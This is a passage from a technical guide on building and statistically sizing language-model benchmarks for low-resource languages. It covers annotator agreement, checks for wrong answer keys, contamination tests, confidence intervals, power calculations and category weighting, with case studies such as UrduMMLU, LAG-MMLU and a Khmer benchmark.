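The numerator of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 0 means guessing and 1 means full agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is more common, estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks each option. The correct answers in UrduMMLU are spread almost evenly across the four positions, so kappa would probably also be close to 0.87.

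The 0.90 excludes items that annotators flagged or were unsure about. With those items included, the two annotators gave the same answer without objection on only 82% of items.

Two annotators can also agree on a wrong answer, though this is rare when agreement is high and their errors are independent. Suppose each annotator is right with probability *a*, the two work independently, and their mistakes fall evenly on the three distractors. They then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)²/3. If they agree on 90% of questions, *a* ≈ 0.95, and only about one agreed answer in a thousand would be wrong. The true error rate is probably higher, because both annotators may have copied the same mistake from the same Wikipedia page. A subject teacher could estimate it by checking a few hundred of the agreed answers.

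In the next cleaning step, Tabassum and colleagues grouped items from both papers and websites that had nearly identical wording. At most 1,536 groups can have held more than one item, and they deleted 820 groups because the answers conflicted. So more than half of the repeated questions had conflicting keys, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in Taiwan. Many of these groups probably contained different questions with similar wording, such as two that differ only in the name of a city. But if some of the conflicts came from wrong keys, the questions without a near-duplicate are likely to contain wrong keys too. Reading fifty of the 820 groups would show which explanation is more common.

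### What a consensus rule removes

Annotators disagree about hard items as well as bad ones, so dropping every disputed item removes both and makes the test easier. For example, if a tenth of the items are disputed and a model answers 50% of those and 80% of the rest correctly, dropping the disputed items raises its score from 77% to 80%.

The rule can also remove local knowledge. Under the UrduMMLU guidelines, annotators had to mark an item as unsure if it needed specialist context that they couldn't quickly find, such as fine points of Islamic law or obscure regional history, and flag "hyper-local trivia" as out of scope. The remaining questions are mostly ones that two people aged 18 to 34 could confirm on the web in about a minute. Language models also learn from the web, so the filter favours facts they have probably seen. A question about a festival in one district might fail it even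 though everyone who lives there knows the answer, and a test of knowledge about a place needs questions like that. The loss in UrduMMLU may be modest, because most of the flags concerned scanning damage.

Which questions pass checking depends on who the annotators are, but few benchmark builders describe them. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that only eight report where their annotators come from or what education they have.

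A better rule is to send disputed items to a third person who knows the subject or the district. Reviewing the 1,611 disagreements in UrduMMLU at two minutes each would take about 54 hours. The builder can then keep the disputed items that have one defensible answer and report the score with and without them.

### KyrgyzRC: 400 items written by hand

A small team can write a native test in a few months of coursework. The nineteen computational linguistics students who corrected the Kyrgyz translations also wrote KyrgyzRC, the reading test on which Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% although it scored at chance on translated HellaSwag. They wrote 400 items, about 21 each, with 100 each from Kyrgyz Wikipedia, news, literature and school mathematics. Each item has a passage of two to five sentences, a question and four options. The students had to write distractors that fit the topic of the passage but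 were clearly wrong.

Four supervisors each checked the language, answer and distractors of the 100 items for one kind of text. A professional linguist then read all 400 items, and ambiguous ones were sent back to their authors for revision or replaced.

This design costs little and produces questions that no model has been trained on. But reviewers see each item with the answer already marked, which makes it easy to accept that answer without questioning it. Turatali and colleagues report no agreement statistic, so a reader can't tell how many of the marked answers are debatable. To check, two people who didn't write the items could answer them without the key, which would take each person under three and a half hours at 30 seconds per item.

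A model may already know the content of the passages. One describes the Great Kyrgyz Khaganate, a medieval state, and the question is in which century it was at its height. A model trained on text about the khaganate can answer "the ninth" without the passage. Running the items without the passages would identify such questions.

### Items that a language model drafts

Drafting questions now takes very little work, so most of the effort in this approach goes into checking them. *Parse* (Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt, 2026) is a Persian test of 10,800 questions, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in batches of 30 because larger batches lowered the quality. Twelve native speakers then rated a tenth of the questions from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.4 for lack of ambiguity, 4.7 for readability and 4.4 for correctness.

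Those averages can hide a bad group of questions. One of the 18 question types in Parse is yes/no comparisons that require linking several facts. Six models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, all scored between 53% and 59% on it when prompted in Persian without examples, and guessing would score 50%. The best of them reached 95% on the simpler yes/no questions that also link facts. If the comparisons were just hard, the larger models should have scored higher. Wrong or arbitrary answer keys would produce this flat pattern, and a model that was right 95% of the time would score 57% if about 42% of the keys were wrong. Checking whether the models are marked wrong on the same questions would help test this.

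A model can also do some of the checking if the builder tests it first. Huang and colleagues made a second Taiwanese test, about everyday life, by having a model write questions from 924 volunteer-written articles. Another model checked each answer key against its article and rejected 256 of 2,939. They trusted this checker because it had caught every faulty key they planted in a trial. In a separate panel of three model judges, two approved 92% to 99% of what they saw, so their votes gave little information.

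Filters can skew a question set. Huang and colleagues first kept only questions that models couldn't answer without the source article. This left questions about registration fees and edition numbers, which test little knowledge of Taiwan, so they dropped the rule. They then kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models had got wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, which wasn't one of the seven, scored 72% on the full set and 59% on the reduced one. Because filtering by human consensus makes a test easier and filtering against models makes it harder, the builder should publish how many items each filter removed.

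### Tests of the language itself

The same combination of model drafts and expert review can produce a test of a language's own rules. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the knowledge a primary school teacher needs to teach reading in Kiswahili. They gave a model syllabuses, teachers' guides and pupils' books. The model listed the facts about the language in each document, with a quotation and location for each, then merged the duplicates and drafted several questions per fact.

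Ten models answered the resulting 307 questions. The builders cut the 85 that all ten got right and others that separated the models poorly, leaving 150. They kept questions that no model answered correctly so that an expert could check whether they were hard or faulty. A teaching expert corrected nine of the 150 and dropped 12, most of them duplicates, though some gave away their answers or had more than one defensible answer. A native speaker who specialises in early literacy then dropped three more and edited ten, leaving 135. Many of these edits added correct answers that the drafting model had missed, an error that only the keys to free-text questions can have.

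The questions are in English. One asks how many consonant sounds the letters *d* and *h* together stand for in the written word *fedha* (the answer is one). Asking in English prevents wrong answers caused by misreading a question in Kiswahili, but it also makes the test easier, and Lelièvre and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound. Someone who had studied Kiswahili grammar could do well without being able to follow a conversation. The test still separates models sharply. The strongest models score above 90% on both the Kiswahili questions and a matching set about English, while the small Qwen3.5 9B scores 51.9% on the Kiswahili questions and 91.7% on the English set.

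Exams for foreign learners test the use of a language more directly. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (Lothritz and Cabot, 2025) uses official Luxembourgish exams from Luxembourg's national language institute. The 630 items cover vocabulary, grammar, reading and transcribed conversation at the six standard European levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for proficient speakers. In one grammar item, the test-taker fills a gap in a sentence about skating on frozen ponds by choosing among four forms of the word for "frozen". One author, who speaks Luxembourgish at a native level, turned the open questions into multiple-choice ones.

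Across 45 models, exam scores correlated weakly (0.27 to 0.39) with the quality of the Luxembourgish headlines and short descriptions that the models wrote, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within groups of similarly sized models, the correlations were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, but for the eight largest models on the headline task they fell to 0.27 and 0.09.

Much of the weakness in the overall correlations comes from the mid-sized models, which wrote decent headlines but scored far below chance on the exams, often under 5%. About a quarter of the items are true/false questions, so random guessing should earn at least 31%. A score of 2% suggests that the scoring script couldn't match the models' answers to the options. Proficiency exams may therefore predict writing ability better than the overall correlations imply, but confirming this would require a rerun with more lenient answer matching.

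### Testing for contamination

If a model saw the test questions during training, its score partly measures memory. This matters most in languages with few tests. If models have memorised a language's only test, there is no other test to check their scores against. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of languages have only one dataset, though the count they give, 48 of 219, works out to 22%.

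When the training data is available, the builder can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such a check on Greek tests, using runs of 13 words. It found 175 of 450 logic items (38.9%) in the training data, and none of the mathematics or commonsense items. The logic questions and the training data came from the same pool of puzzles, the one source the original script had not checked. Removing the contaminated items moved the scores of different versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points, enough to change their order.

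A search for matching words will miss paraphrases and translations. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four open models received increasing amounts of test material in Arabic and then took the original tests in English. All four improved on English MMLU. A translated test can therefore be contaminated even if its wording is new, so the search has to cover the English originals as well.

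Few companies release their training data, so builders usually have to look for signs in a model's answers:

- Look at items whose published key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU items contain errors, and treats a model that gives the recorded wrong answer as possible evidence of memorisation. On fifty four-option items with wrong keys, a guesser would match about 12 or 13 and a well-informed model far fewer. A model that matches 40 has probably seen the key, unless the wrong answers are common misconceptions.
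- Ask each question with the options in their original order and again in a shuffled order. A model that has learned "the answer is B" will do worse the second time. This doesn't catch a model that remembers the text of the answer.
- Compare exam papers from before and after the end of the model's training data. The newer papers may simply be harder, so the comparison also needs an older model that saw neither set.

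Builders can also keep some questions unpublished. Lelièvre and colleagues published 20 questions per language and give the full set to researchers on request. This leaves fewer readers able to find errors in the answer key. An open benchmark should still keep its test items out of the parts meant for training or worked examples. Huang and colleagues found that 136 of the 20,160 test items in TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, also appear word for word in those parts.

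### A checking procedure

The following checks apply to items from any source, and the cheap ones come first within each step.

1. Compare the extracted text with the original page. In one Urdu physics question the scan lost the raised figures, which made every option wrong. Answer grids need special care, because a shift of one cell gives every question its neighbour's answer. Even the 0.68% of wrong words that Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *INDICPARAM*, found after manual correction would put an error in roughly one 15-word item in ten.
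2. Remove items that depend on something missing, such as a figure or a previous question. A keyword search isn't enough. Huang and colleagues removed 6,113 items that referred to a figure, and a later reading of all the subjects turned up 2,180 more unusable items, mostly questions about figures that the search had missed. An early, looser version of the search had also deleted good questions about library science, because the Chinese word for "book" contains the character for "picture".
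3. Check the keys. Two people should answer each item without seeing the key, and repeated questions should have the same answer. Compare the text of the answers, because the letters change when the options change order. Then run several strong models and have a person read every item that at most one of them gets right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys that this method found in a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The method works less well in languages where all the models are weak.
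4. Look for second right answers. Ask a fluent reader whether anyone could defend another option. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical signal that picks out suspect items for review. A native Thai speaker who used it on a Thai exam benchmark found many ambiguous and culturally biased questions, which outsiders often miss even with translation software.
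5. Look for items that a model can solve without the question. Show a model only the options, and for reading tests the question without the passage. On 1,000 four-option items, a score above about 28% is unlikely to be luck. Also try always choosing the longest option, since writers tend to make the right answer the most complete. A text search will find questions that contain their own answer, which *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) lists among the faults of a Korean exam benchmark.
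6. Spread the correct answers evenly over the positions. The model that drafted the Taiwanese everyday questions put the right answer in option A 84% of the time, so a program that always answered A would have scored 84%. After shuffling, it scored 24.9%, and choosing the longest option scored 26.6%. Options such as "none of these" or "both A and B" need attention before shuffling, because their meaning can depend on where they stand.

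### What wrong keys do to a score

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. For other models the loss is smaller, because a wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong key. With four options, a share *e* of wrong keys, and mistakes that fall evenly on the distractors, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/3

The first term counts right answers on items with good keys, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a bad key.

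| True accuracy | Score with 5% wrong keys | Score with 10% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 57.7% | 55.3% |
| 80% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

Wrong answer keys lower a model's score more the more accurate it is, and they don't affect the expected score of a model that guesses at random. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a true gap of 20 points between two models shrinks to 18.7, which rarely matters.

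Wrong answer keys do more harm when they match common misconceptions. Suppose 50 keys in a 1,000-item test do. A strong model answers all 50 items correctly and gets no credit for them. A weaker model gives the misconception as its answer on 30, for which it gets credit, and answers the other 20 correctly. The strong model should lead by 30 items on this group but instead trails by 30, which shifts the gap on the whole test by six percentage points. If its true lead on the whole test was four points, it will appear to be two points behind.

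Errors also cluster by subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that 57% of the virology questions reviewed had errors and about a third had the wrong answer key. A random check of 200 items from all of MMLU would include only two or three virology questions and would probably miss the problem, so the sample should include a few dozen items from each subject.

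## How many questions a test needs

Wrong answer keys and bad translations bias a score in a particular direction, and adding questions doesn't fix that. Scores also vary by chance, because a different selection of equally suitable questions would have given a different percentage. This error shrinks at a predictable rate as the test grows, but few people calculate it in advance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

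### The error in one score

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all questions of some kind correctly, and a builder draws *n* of them at random. Each item scores 1 or 0, and a result of that sort has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The true *p* is unknown, so the builder uses the observed score instead. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the builder repeated the draw many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

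For a score of 70% on 500 items, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.020, or 2.0 points, so the interval runs from 66% to 74%. The table repeats this calculation for other test sizes. The two smallest are those of single subjects in *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a 500-item test in Latvian and Giriama.

| Items | Where a test of this size occurs | Standard error | 95% interval for a score of 70% |
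|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Clinical knowledge in LAG-MMLU | 11.8 points | 47% to 93% |
| 57 | Professional law in LAG-MMLU | 6.1 points | 58% to 82% |
| 224 | Estonian part of INCLUDE | 3.1 points | 64% to 76% |
| 500 | All of LAG-MMLU | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |
| 2,000 | | 1.0 point | 68% to 72% |

Halving the error requires four times as many items. The variance is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.25, so a builder who can't predict how models will score can plan with that value instead of 0.21.

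The formula treats the items as a random sample from a larger pool, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes as a hypothetical, unseen population of questions. Five hundred items from a shuffled MMLU fit this assumption. A few exam papers that happened to be online fit it less well, and the interval is then too narrow. The formula also applies only to item-weighted scores, since a score that weights categories equally has a different standard error. A human baseline has further uncertainty because it depends on which people took the test.

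### Small samples and scores near 100%

The simple (Wald) interval fails when a model gets nearly everything right or wrong. If a model answers all 15 clinical questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. With 14 right, it runs from 81% to 106%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score, and it works out the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the score. With an observed score *p* and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

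(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% Wilson interval is 80% to 100% for a score of 15 out of 15, and 70% to 99% for 14 out of 15. A common rule of thumb is to use it whenever the model got fewer than about ten items right or fewer than about ten wrong. Using it for every score does no harm, since at 70% on 500 items its ends are within 0.2 points of those of the simpler normal-approximation interval.

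For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the items thousands of times. The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Most people use scores to find out which of two models is better. Suppose model A scores 74% and model B 70% on the same 500 items. Their confidence intervals overlap, but that isn't enough to decide whether A is better, because an unusually easy set of questions would raise both scores.

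A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better. Suppose that on a 500-question test, model A alone was right on 60 questions and model B alone on 40. McNemar's test checks whether a 60–40 split could easily come from 100 coin tosses. The lead of 20 divided by √100 is 2.0 standard errors, which is just significant at the usual 5% level. If the same two scores had come from separate sets of 500 questions, the 4-point gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

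Readers can't run this test from two published percentages. They need each model's result on each item, so a builder should publish those too.

The same reasoning gives the number of items a comparison needs. Let *d* be the share of items on which exactly one model is right, 0.20 in the example, and *g* the true gap between the models. The standard error of the measured gap is about √(*d*/*n*). Two conditions then set *n*:

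- The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real. Two equally good models will pass this bar only 5% of the time.
- The true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the bar. The measured gap will then clear it in 80% of tests of that size, a share called the power of the test.

Together these require *g* = 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*), which rearranges to

*n* = 7.84 × *d* / *g*²

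With *d* = 0.20, detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0009, or about 1,740 items. Solving the formula for the gap gives the smallest detectable difference, which for 500 items is 2.8 × √(0.20/500), or 5.6 points.

| Items on which exactly one model is right | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 items | 871 | 314 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,742 | 627 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 2,613 | 941 |

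The smallest detectable difference is larger than the measured gap needed for significance, though the two are easily confused. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that tests miss true gaps below the smallest detectable difference more often than they find them, but can still find them. With 500 items and *d* = 0.20, any measured gap above 3.9 points is significant. If the true gap is 3 points, about a third of such tests will find it, and all of those will overstate it because a measured gap must be above 3.9 points to be significant.

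Partly because of that tendency to exaggerate, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) urged language researchers to calculate power before running an experiment. In the paper's simulation method, the researcher assumes a true gap and a rate of agreement between the models, generates thousands of result sets, and counts how many are significant. The formula above is a quick approximation to this, and the simulation is safer when the models differ on only a few dozen items. The paper found that several English tests had too little power. MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, has 1,725 items and could reliably detect improvements of about 1.6 points, but the improvements that papers claimed on it averaged 0.6.

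The hard part is estimating *d* before the test exists. Card and colleagues suggest using validation data, past results on the same benchmark or, failing both, a mid-range assumption. A new low-resource test has no past results, so a pilot is the best choice. Their evidence on pilots is encouraging. On the English test SQuAD 2.0, the rate at which pairs of models agreed on validation items had a correlation of 0.99 with the rate at which they agreed on test items.

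Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a similar calculation, which gives 969 questions for a 3-point gap. That calculation assumes a variance of 1/9, equivalent to *d* of about 0.11. Many pairs of models disagree more than that, and with *d* = 0.20 a 1,000-question test can usually detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

Pairing still reduces the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five small open models on four English tests and found that the method for separate samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired method. But 11 of the 40 comparisons fell short of 80% power, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less.

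Kotawala also describes a mistake that users of standard software can make. A test needs 1,028 items to compare two models that score 65% and 60% and whose results have a correlation of 0.30. Three common tools, including G\*Power and the R package pwr, give a figure for each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation, which seems the natural adjustment, gets 515.

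### LAG-MMLU: 500 questions in Latvian and Giriama

Etori and colleagues set out to test models in Latvian and in Giriama, a Bantu language that about 700,000 people speak on the Kenyan coast and that no earlier benchmark had covered. They shuffled MMLU and kept the first 500 items. A native speaker translated these into Giriama by hand. For Latvian, they ran the items through MyMemory, a free translation service, and a native speaker corrected the output. Eight models then answered all 500 items in each language. These are their scores without worked examples in the prompt:

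| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama | 95% interval for Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92.8% | 88.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% to 74.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 78.2% | 54.8% | 50.4% to 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 75.6% | 53.2% | 48.8% to 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% | 47.8% to 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0% | 70.3% | 51.4% | 47.0% to 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 70.7% | 49.8% | 45.4% to 54.2% |
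| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% | 36.7% to 45.3% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 49.3% | 35.6% | 31.4% to 39.8% |

Five hundred items are plenty to support the main findings, that every model does worst in Giriama and that o1 leads there by 16 points. Five hundred is too few to rank the five models that scored between 49.8% and 54.8%. Two models with accuracies near 50% could easily disagree on 30% of the items, and the smallest detectable difference would then be about 7 points.

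The test also gives little information about any single subject. Its 500 items were drawn at random from MMLU's 14,042, so they roughly keep MMLU's imbalance across subjects. There are 57 items on professional law, 31 on moral scenarios and 15 on clinical knowledge, but only one each on anatomy and econometrics, so a model's anatomy score can only be 0% or 100%. College biology and medical genetics have no items, and 40 of the other 55 subjects have fewer than ten. Such small counts are expected in a draw of this size, because a subject with 100 items in MMLU would get only three or four on average.

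### A gain too small for the test to see

The project's most important suggestion for other builders is that unedited machine translation may be good enough for benchmarks in languages like Latvian, but this rests on fewer items. The conference paper, also called *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025), tested six models on 112 random MMLU items. Each model answered the Latvian items twice, once as translated by MyMemory and once after a fluent annotator had corrected the translation. This comparison was impossible for Giriama because the software kept identifying the language as Swahili. The models averaged 71.3% on the raw translation and 74.3% on the edited one, a difference that Etori and colleagues report was not significant.

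A non-significant result would support that conclusion if the test could have detected a gain worth having, but this test couldn't. The only significance test the paper describes is for scores from separate samples. For one model with scores of 74.3% and 71.3% on 112 items, that method gives a confidence interval for the gain of about −9 to +15 points. A paired test would be more sensitive. If editing changes the outcome on a tenth of the items, a paired test on 112 items would usually detect a gain of 8 points or more, but detecting a 3-point gain would take about 870 items.

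The results suggest a real gain. Five of the six models scored higher on the edited text, and the sixth, Mistral Large, got one fewer item right. In total, the models gave 20 more correct answers. Those 20 answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the sample size of 672 that the paper gives for its averages counts the same 112 items once for each model.

*First Steps in Benchmarking Latvian in Large Language Models* (Skadiņa, Bakanovs and Darģis, 2025) also reports gains. Editing the sociology questions of a machine-translated MMLU raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 78.8% to 81.8% and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 81.8% to 90.9%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the models answered only 33 or 66 questions. Each gain may therefore amount to only one to six answers. On 260 edited items from COPA, a test of cause and effect, three older models gained 0.4, 1.2 and 4.2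 points. Across the two papers, the edited text gave the higher score in 10 of 11 comparisons, so editing probably does raise scores, though by an uncertain amount.

The average gap between English and Latvian was 12.3 points with the raw machine translation and 9.3 with the edited one, so about a quarter of the apparent language gap came from the translation. That three-point difference would matter for some claims, but the machine translation was good enough for ranking models, since all six finished in the same order on both versions.

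To show that editing is unnecessary, a builder has to choose the largest gain that is safe to ignore, say 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below it. This takes two to three thousand items if the true gain is zero and editing changes the outcome on a tenth of the items.

### When an item counts for less than one

The formulas so far assume that every item adds separate information. Often it doesn't, and the test is then smaller than its item count.

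Reading tests are the most common example of tests with related questions. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss every question about it. If each passage has *m* questions, and *r* is the correlation between results on two questions about the same passage, the effective size is the number of questions divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. A test of 300 questions, five to a passage, with *r* = 0.2, is as precise as 300/1.8, or about 167, unrelated questions. The loss is much larger for DROP, an English reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which leaves DROP about as precise as 1,030 unrelated questions.

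Near-duplicates have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a test has 500 items, 100 of which are reworded copies of another 100, and a model always gets both versions of a question right or both wrong. The test has 400 distinct questions, but 100 of them count double, so its effective size is 500² / (300 × 1² + 100 × 2²), or about 357. Deleting the copies would make the test more precise by raising its effective size to 400.

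Results can cluster by subject as well as by passage. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder English test with 12,032 items in 14 subjects. The test could not separate four of the nine pairs, or six after Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject. One pair was 6.6 points apart, but the lead came mostly from particular subjects, so the correction raised the estimated number of items needed from 432 to 13,621. The correction matters for predicting which model will do better on subjects outside the test, but a builder who makes claims only about the 14 subjects in it can leave it out.

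Repeated answers help less than new questions. Asking a model the same question ten times and averaging reduces the randomness in its answers, but not the randomness from which questions are on the test. In Miller's worked example, a test of 198 questions can detect a gap between models as small as 13.2 points when each model answers once and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. More repeats could not lower this below 6.6 points. Counting the ten answers as ten separate questions would make the test look far more precise than it is.

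Translations of the same question are not independent questions either. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, which are 250 questions in ten languages. After Miller's correction, they give about as much precision as 710 independent questions.

Testing many languages also makes false positives more likely. If two models are equally good in all 42 languages of Global-MMLU and a developer tests each language at the 5% level, about two languages will show a significant difference by chance. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that with 40 comparisons, this roughly doubles the number of items each comparison needs.

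### Fifty questions in Khmer

Some tests have to be small, such as *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026), for which a native speaker wrote 50 questions in 13 categories from the Cambodian school curriculum. One question is why Tonle Sap Lake changes size between the dry and rainy seasons. Models answer in a few sentences. Software scores each answer without a language model as judge, checking for required keywords and counting how many of its phrases also occur in 18,274 reference answers written by nine models.

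Loem and colleagues had each model answer all 50 questions ten times, which makes 500 answers per model. By the calculation above, these are equivalent to about 125 questions answered once, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions and answers are simply right or wrong. That is a gain over asking 50 questions once, but the benchmark's scores are graded, so the figure won't apply exactly.

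Changing the reference answers also had little effect on the ranking of 19 models, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. But both rankings in each comparison used the same questions, so this check can't show whether another 50 questions would give the same order.

The native speaker who wrote the questions rated 240 answers from six models without knowing which model had written them. When one answer came from a leading model and the other from a small open one, the software ranked the pair in the same order as the rater 97.4% of the time. When both came from leading models, it did so 59.8% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones in Khmer, but there is little sign that it can rank the strong ones.

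More questions might not fix that. A longer test would average out random mistakes by the software, but not a bias towards certain phrasings, and there is some evidence of such a bias. Replacing the reference answers written by one model with answers from another family lowered the first model's score by about 0.03 to 0.05, on a scale where the reference answers themselves score about 1. Other models in its family also scored lower. Loem and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring each model without its own reference answers, but they keep those written by other models in its family. They list the 50 questions and the single rater among the study's limitations.

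### A small clean test or a large flawed one

Builders with little money often have to choose between a few hundred items checked by people and many thousands of unchecked ones. In the 500-item LAG-MMLU, translation turned the option "Not wrong, Wrong" into "Not wrong, Not wrong" in some Latvian items. Etori and colleagues report that faults like this affected 6% of the items and widened the gap between English and Latvian by 2 points. The faulty items probably come from moral scenarios, where the options take this form. That subject makes up 31 of the 500 items and 6.4% of the full MMLU, so translating all 14,042 items the same way would still widen the gap by about 2 points.

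Random and systematic error combine as √(standard error² + systematic error²). For a model at 70%, the two tests compare as follows:

| | 500 clean items | 14,042 items with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Systematic error | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Combined error | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Smallest detectable difference between two models (*d* = 0.20) | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |

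For the claim "this model gets 70% in Latvian", the 500 clean items are as good as 28 times as many flawed ones, and they would be better if the flaws were slightly worse. The published confidence interval for the large test would also be misleadingly narrow, because it covers only random error and not the error caused by the flaws.

A large test with some faulty items is more reliable than a smaller, cleaner one for deciding which of two close models is better, provided the faults lower both scores by about the same amount and so leave the gap unchanged. But wrong answer keys that match common misconceptions reward the weaker model, and a garbled option may hurt a model with poor Latvian more than one with good Latvian. Extra items add nothing if most are as bad as those in the Icelandic HellaSwag, where annotators accepted none of the 250 they read.

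A builder doesn't have to clean every item. Once the systematic error is half the standard error, it adds only about 12% to the combined error, and the money is better spent on new items. Singh and colleagues avoid choosing between a clean test and a large one by publishing both the human-verified Global-MMLU Lite, with about 6,000 items across 23 languages, and the full Global-MMLU. A developer can use the Lite version to estimate how well a model does in a language, then use the full version to look for small differences between models. If the models rank differently on the two sets, flaws in the larger one are the first thing to investigate.

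### Setting the number from the claim

The steps below follow a Yorùbá test of school subjects whose builder wants to compare three models.

1. Write the claim as a number. For a comparison, this is the smallest gap that would change a decision. Here it is 4 points.
2. If the claim is about one model's score, choose the margin *m* that readers can accept. The test needs 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² items. At 70% accuracy, a margin of 5 points takes 323 items and a margin of 3 points takes 896.
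3. For a comparison, run a pilot of about 150 items with two of the models. Suppose exactly one model is right on 30 of them, so *d* is 0.20. A pilot this small could easily be off by several points, so plan with 0.25. The test needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.04² = 1,225 items.
4. Allow for items that belong together. With three questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1, multiply by 1.2, which gives 1,470.
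5. Allow for the number of comparisons. Three models make three pairs, and testing each at 5%/3 multiplies the number by about 1.33, for a total of about 1,960.
6. Add the items that checking will remove. UrduMMLU's annotation step removed 18% of its exam questions, and at that rate the builder must collect about 2,390. If professionals translate them at the two dollars per question that Alhanai and colleagues paid, that costs nearly $5,000.
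7. Repeat the calculation for each subject that will have its own published score. Ten subjects with a margin of 5 points each need about 3,230 items between them, so it may be better to merge subjects or leave the subject scores out.
8. If the total is more than the budget allows, change the claim. With 600 items left after checking, the same test will usually reveal gaps of about 7 points. The builder can still publish it, with that figure next to the scores.

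## How the mix of categories changes the score

The mix of subjects in a test changes its overall score, even if every item is sound, because models do better in some subjects than in others. A builder who has worked out that a test needs 2,000 items therefore still has to decide how many should be about biology, literature or local law. The way the builder combines the subject scores into one total also affects the overall score.

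### Three ways to weight the same answers

An overall score is a weighted sum of category accuracies:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Here *a* is the model's accuracy in a category, *w* is that category's weight, and the *k* weights add up to 1. The three common kinds of score differ only in their weights.

| Score | Weight of a category | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Item-weighted | Its share of the test's items | Accuracy on questions in the proportions the builder happened to collect |
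| Equal-category | 1/*k* | Accuracy in the average category |
| Target-mix | A share that the builder states in advance | Accuracy on questions in the proportions of an intended use |

The item-weighted score doesn't require the builder to choose weights, but categories with more questions count for more. Equal weights prevent that. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a comparison of multilingual training datasets, uses them so that a category with many tests can't dominate the total. A target mix suits a test with a known use. If a third of the questions that pupils send to a homework app are about maths, maths can have a weight of one third, however many maths items the builder found.

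The standard error extends the formula for a single score. With *n* now the number of items in a category, a weight multiplies that category's variance by the weight squared:

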